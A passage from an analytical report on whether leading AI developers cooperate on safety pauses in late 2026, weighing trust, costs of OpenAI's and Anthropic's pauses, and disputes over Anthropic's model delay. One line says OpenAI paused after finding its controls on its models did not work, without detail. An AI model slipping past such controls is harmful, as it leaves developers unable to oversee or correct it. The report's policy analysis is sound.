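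So the rules could both reduce the risk of a disaster and protect the leading companies. Congress could limit that protection by paying for tests of smaller developers' models and by giving companies no say in who the evaluators are. It could take both steps without determining Amodei's motives.

### The five factors at the end of 2026

| Factor | Strength | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Weak | OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models, but neither can confirm that the other has paused |
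| Shared upside | Moderate | Several companies can profit at once, but they have no plan to share the gains from transformative AI |
| Low exposure | Mixed | OpenAI and Anthropic survived short pauses, but a longer one could use up a lead of a few months |
| Low advantage | Weak | The leaders are close together, and AI that speeds up research increases the reward for continuing |
| Shared downside | Strong among many developers, weak in the White House | Developers' leaders and staff warn of catastrophe, while Trump thinks the fears are overblown |

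The low score for trust is partly personal. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the race towards ever more powerful models on a deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' negotiations in September were therefore a notable change, even without a finished contract.

Cooperation on sharing the benefits of AI is the hardest kind to judge. Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This is easy to promise while several companies sell similar models, but it would be much harder to honour if one pulled far ahead.

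### What did restraint cost?

There is strong evidence that many people at rival companies accept the argument for cooperation. More than a thousand employees signed a statement that a way to slow down is needed, and the heads of competing companies publicly endorsed Amodei's call. But signing requires little sacrifice, and Amodei himself says that a reputation for responsible practices helps Anthropic recruit. Evidence that a company gave something up is more persuasive but less common.

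Anthropic may have made the largest sacrifice before any of the essays appeared. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but the model could find software flaws, which suggests that customers would have paid well for it.

OpenAI also describes its September pause as costly. The pause interrupted work on its most capable models, so some cost is very likely. But OpenAI had just discovered that its controls did not work, which gave it ordinary reasons to stop, including fear of lawsuits and of damage to its own systems. By November it was releasing a new frontier model.

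How much Anthropic's six-week delay set it back is disputed. If its models are improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR estimated, six weeks amounts to more than 11 weeks of progress at the old pace. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Anthropic had also told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, so the delay was not a new concession on November 30. The October filing does make the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

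The delay did not cause Anthropic's shares to fall either. They rose 15.9 percent that day, but index funds had to buy them at the close, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic also kept selling its existing products, and had released two models only three weeks earlier.

None of these steps was cooperation as Askell and colleagues defined it. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped for their own reasons and chose their own conditions for resuming. Neither made its pause depend on what the other did, and no competitor responded by announcing a matching pause. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, a pledge Tech Trenches criticised in June, but its rivals never met that condition.

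Anthropic plans to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. If a competitor has moved ahead by then, an extension would put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage than the first six weeks.
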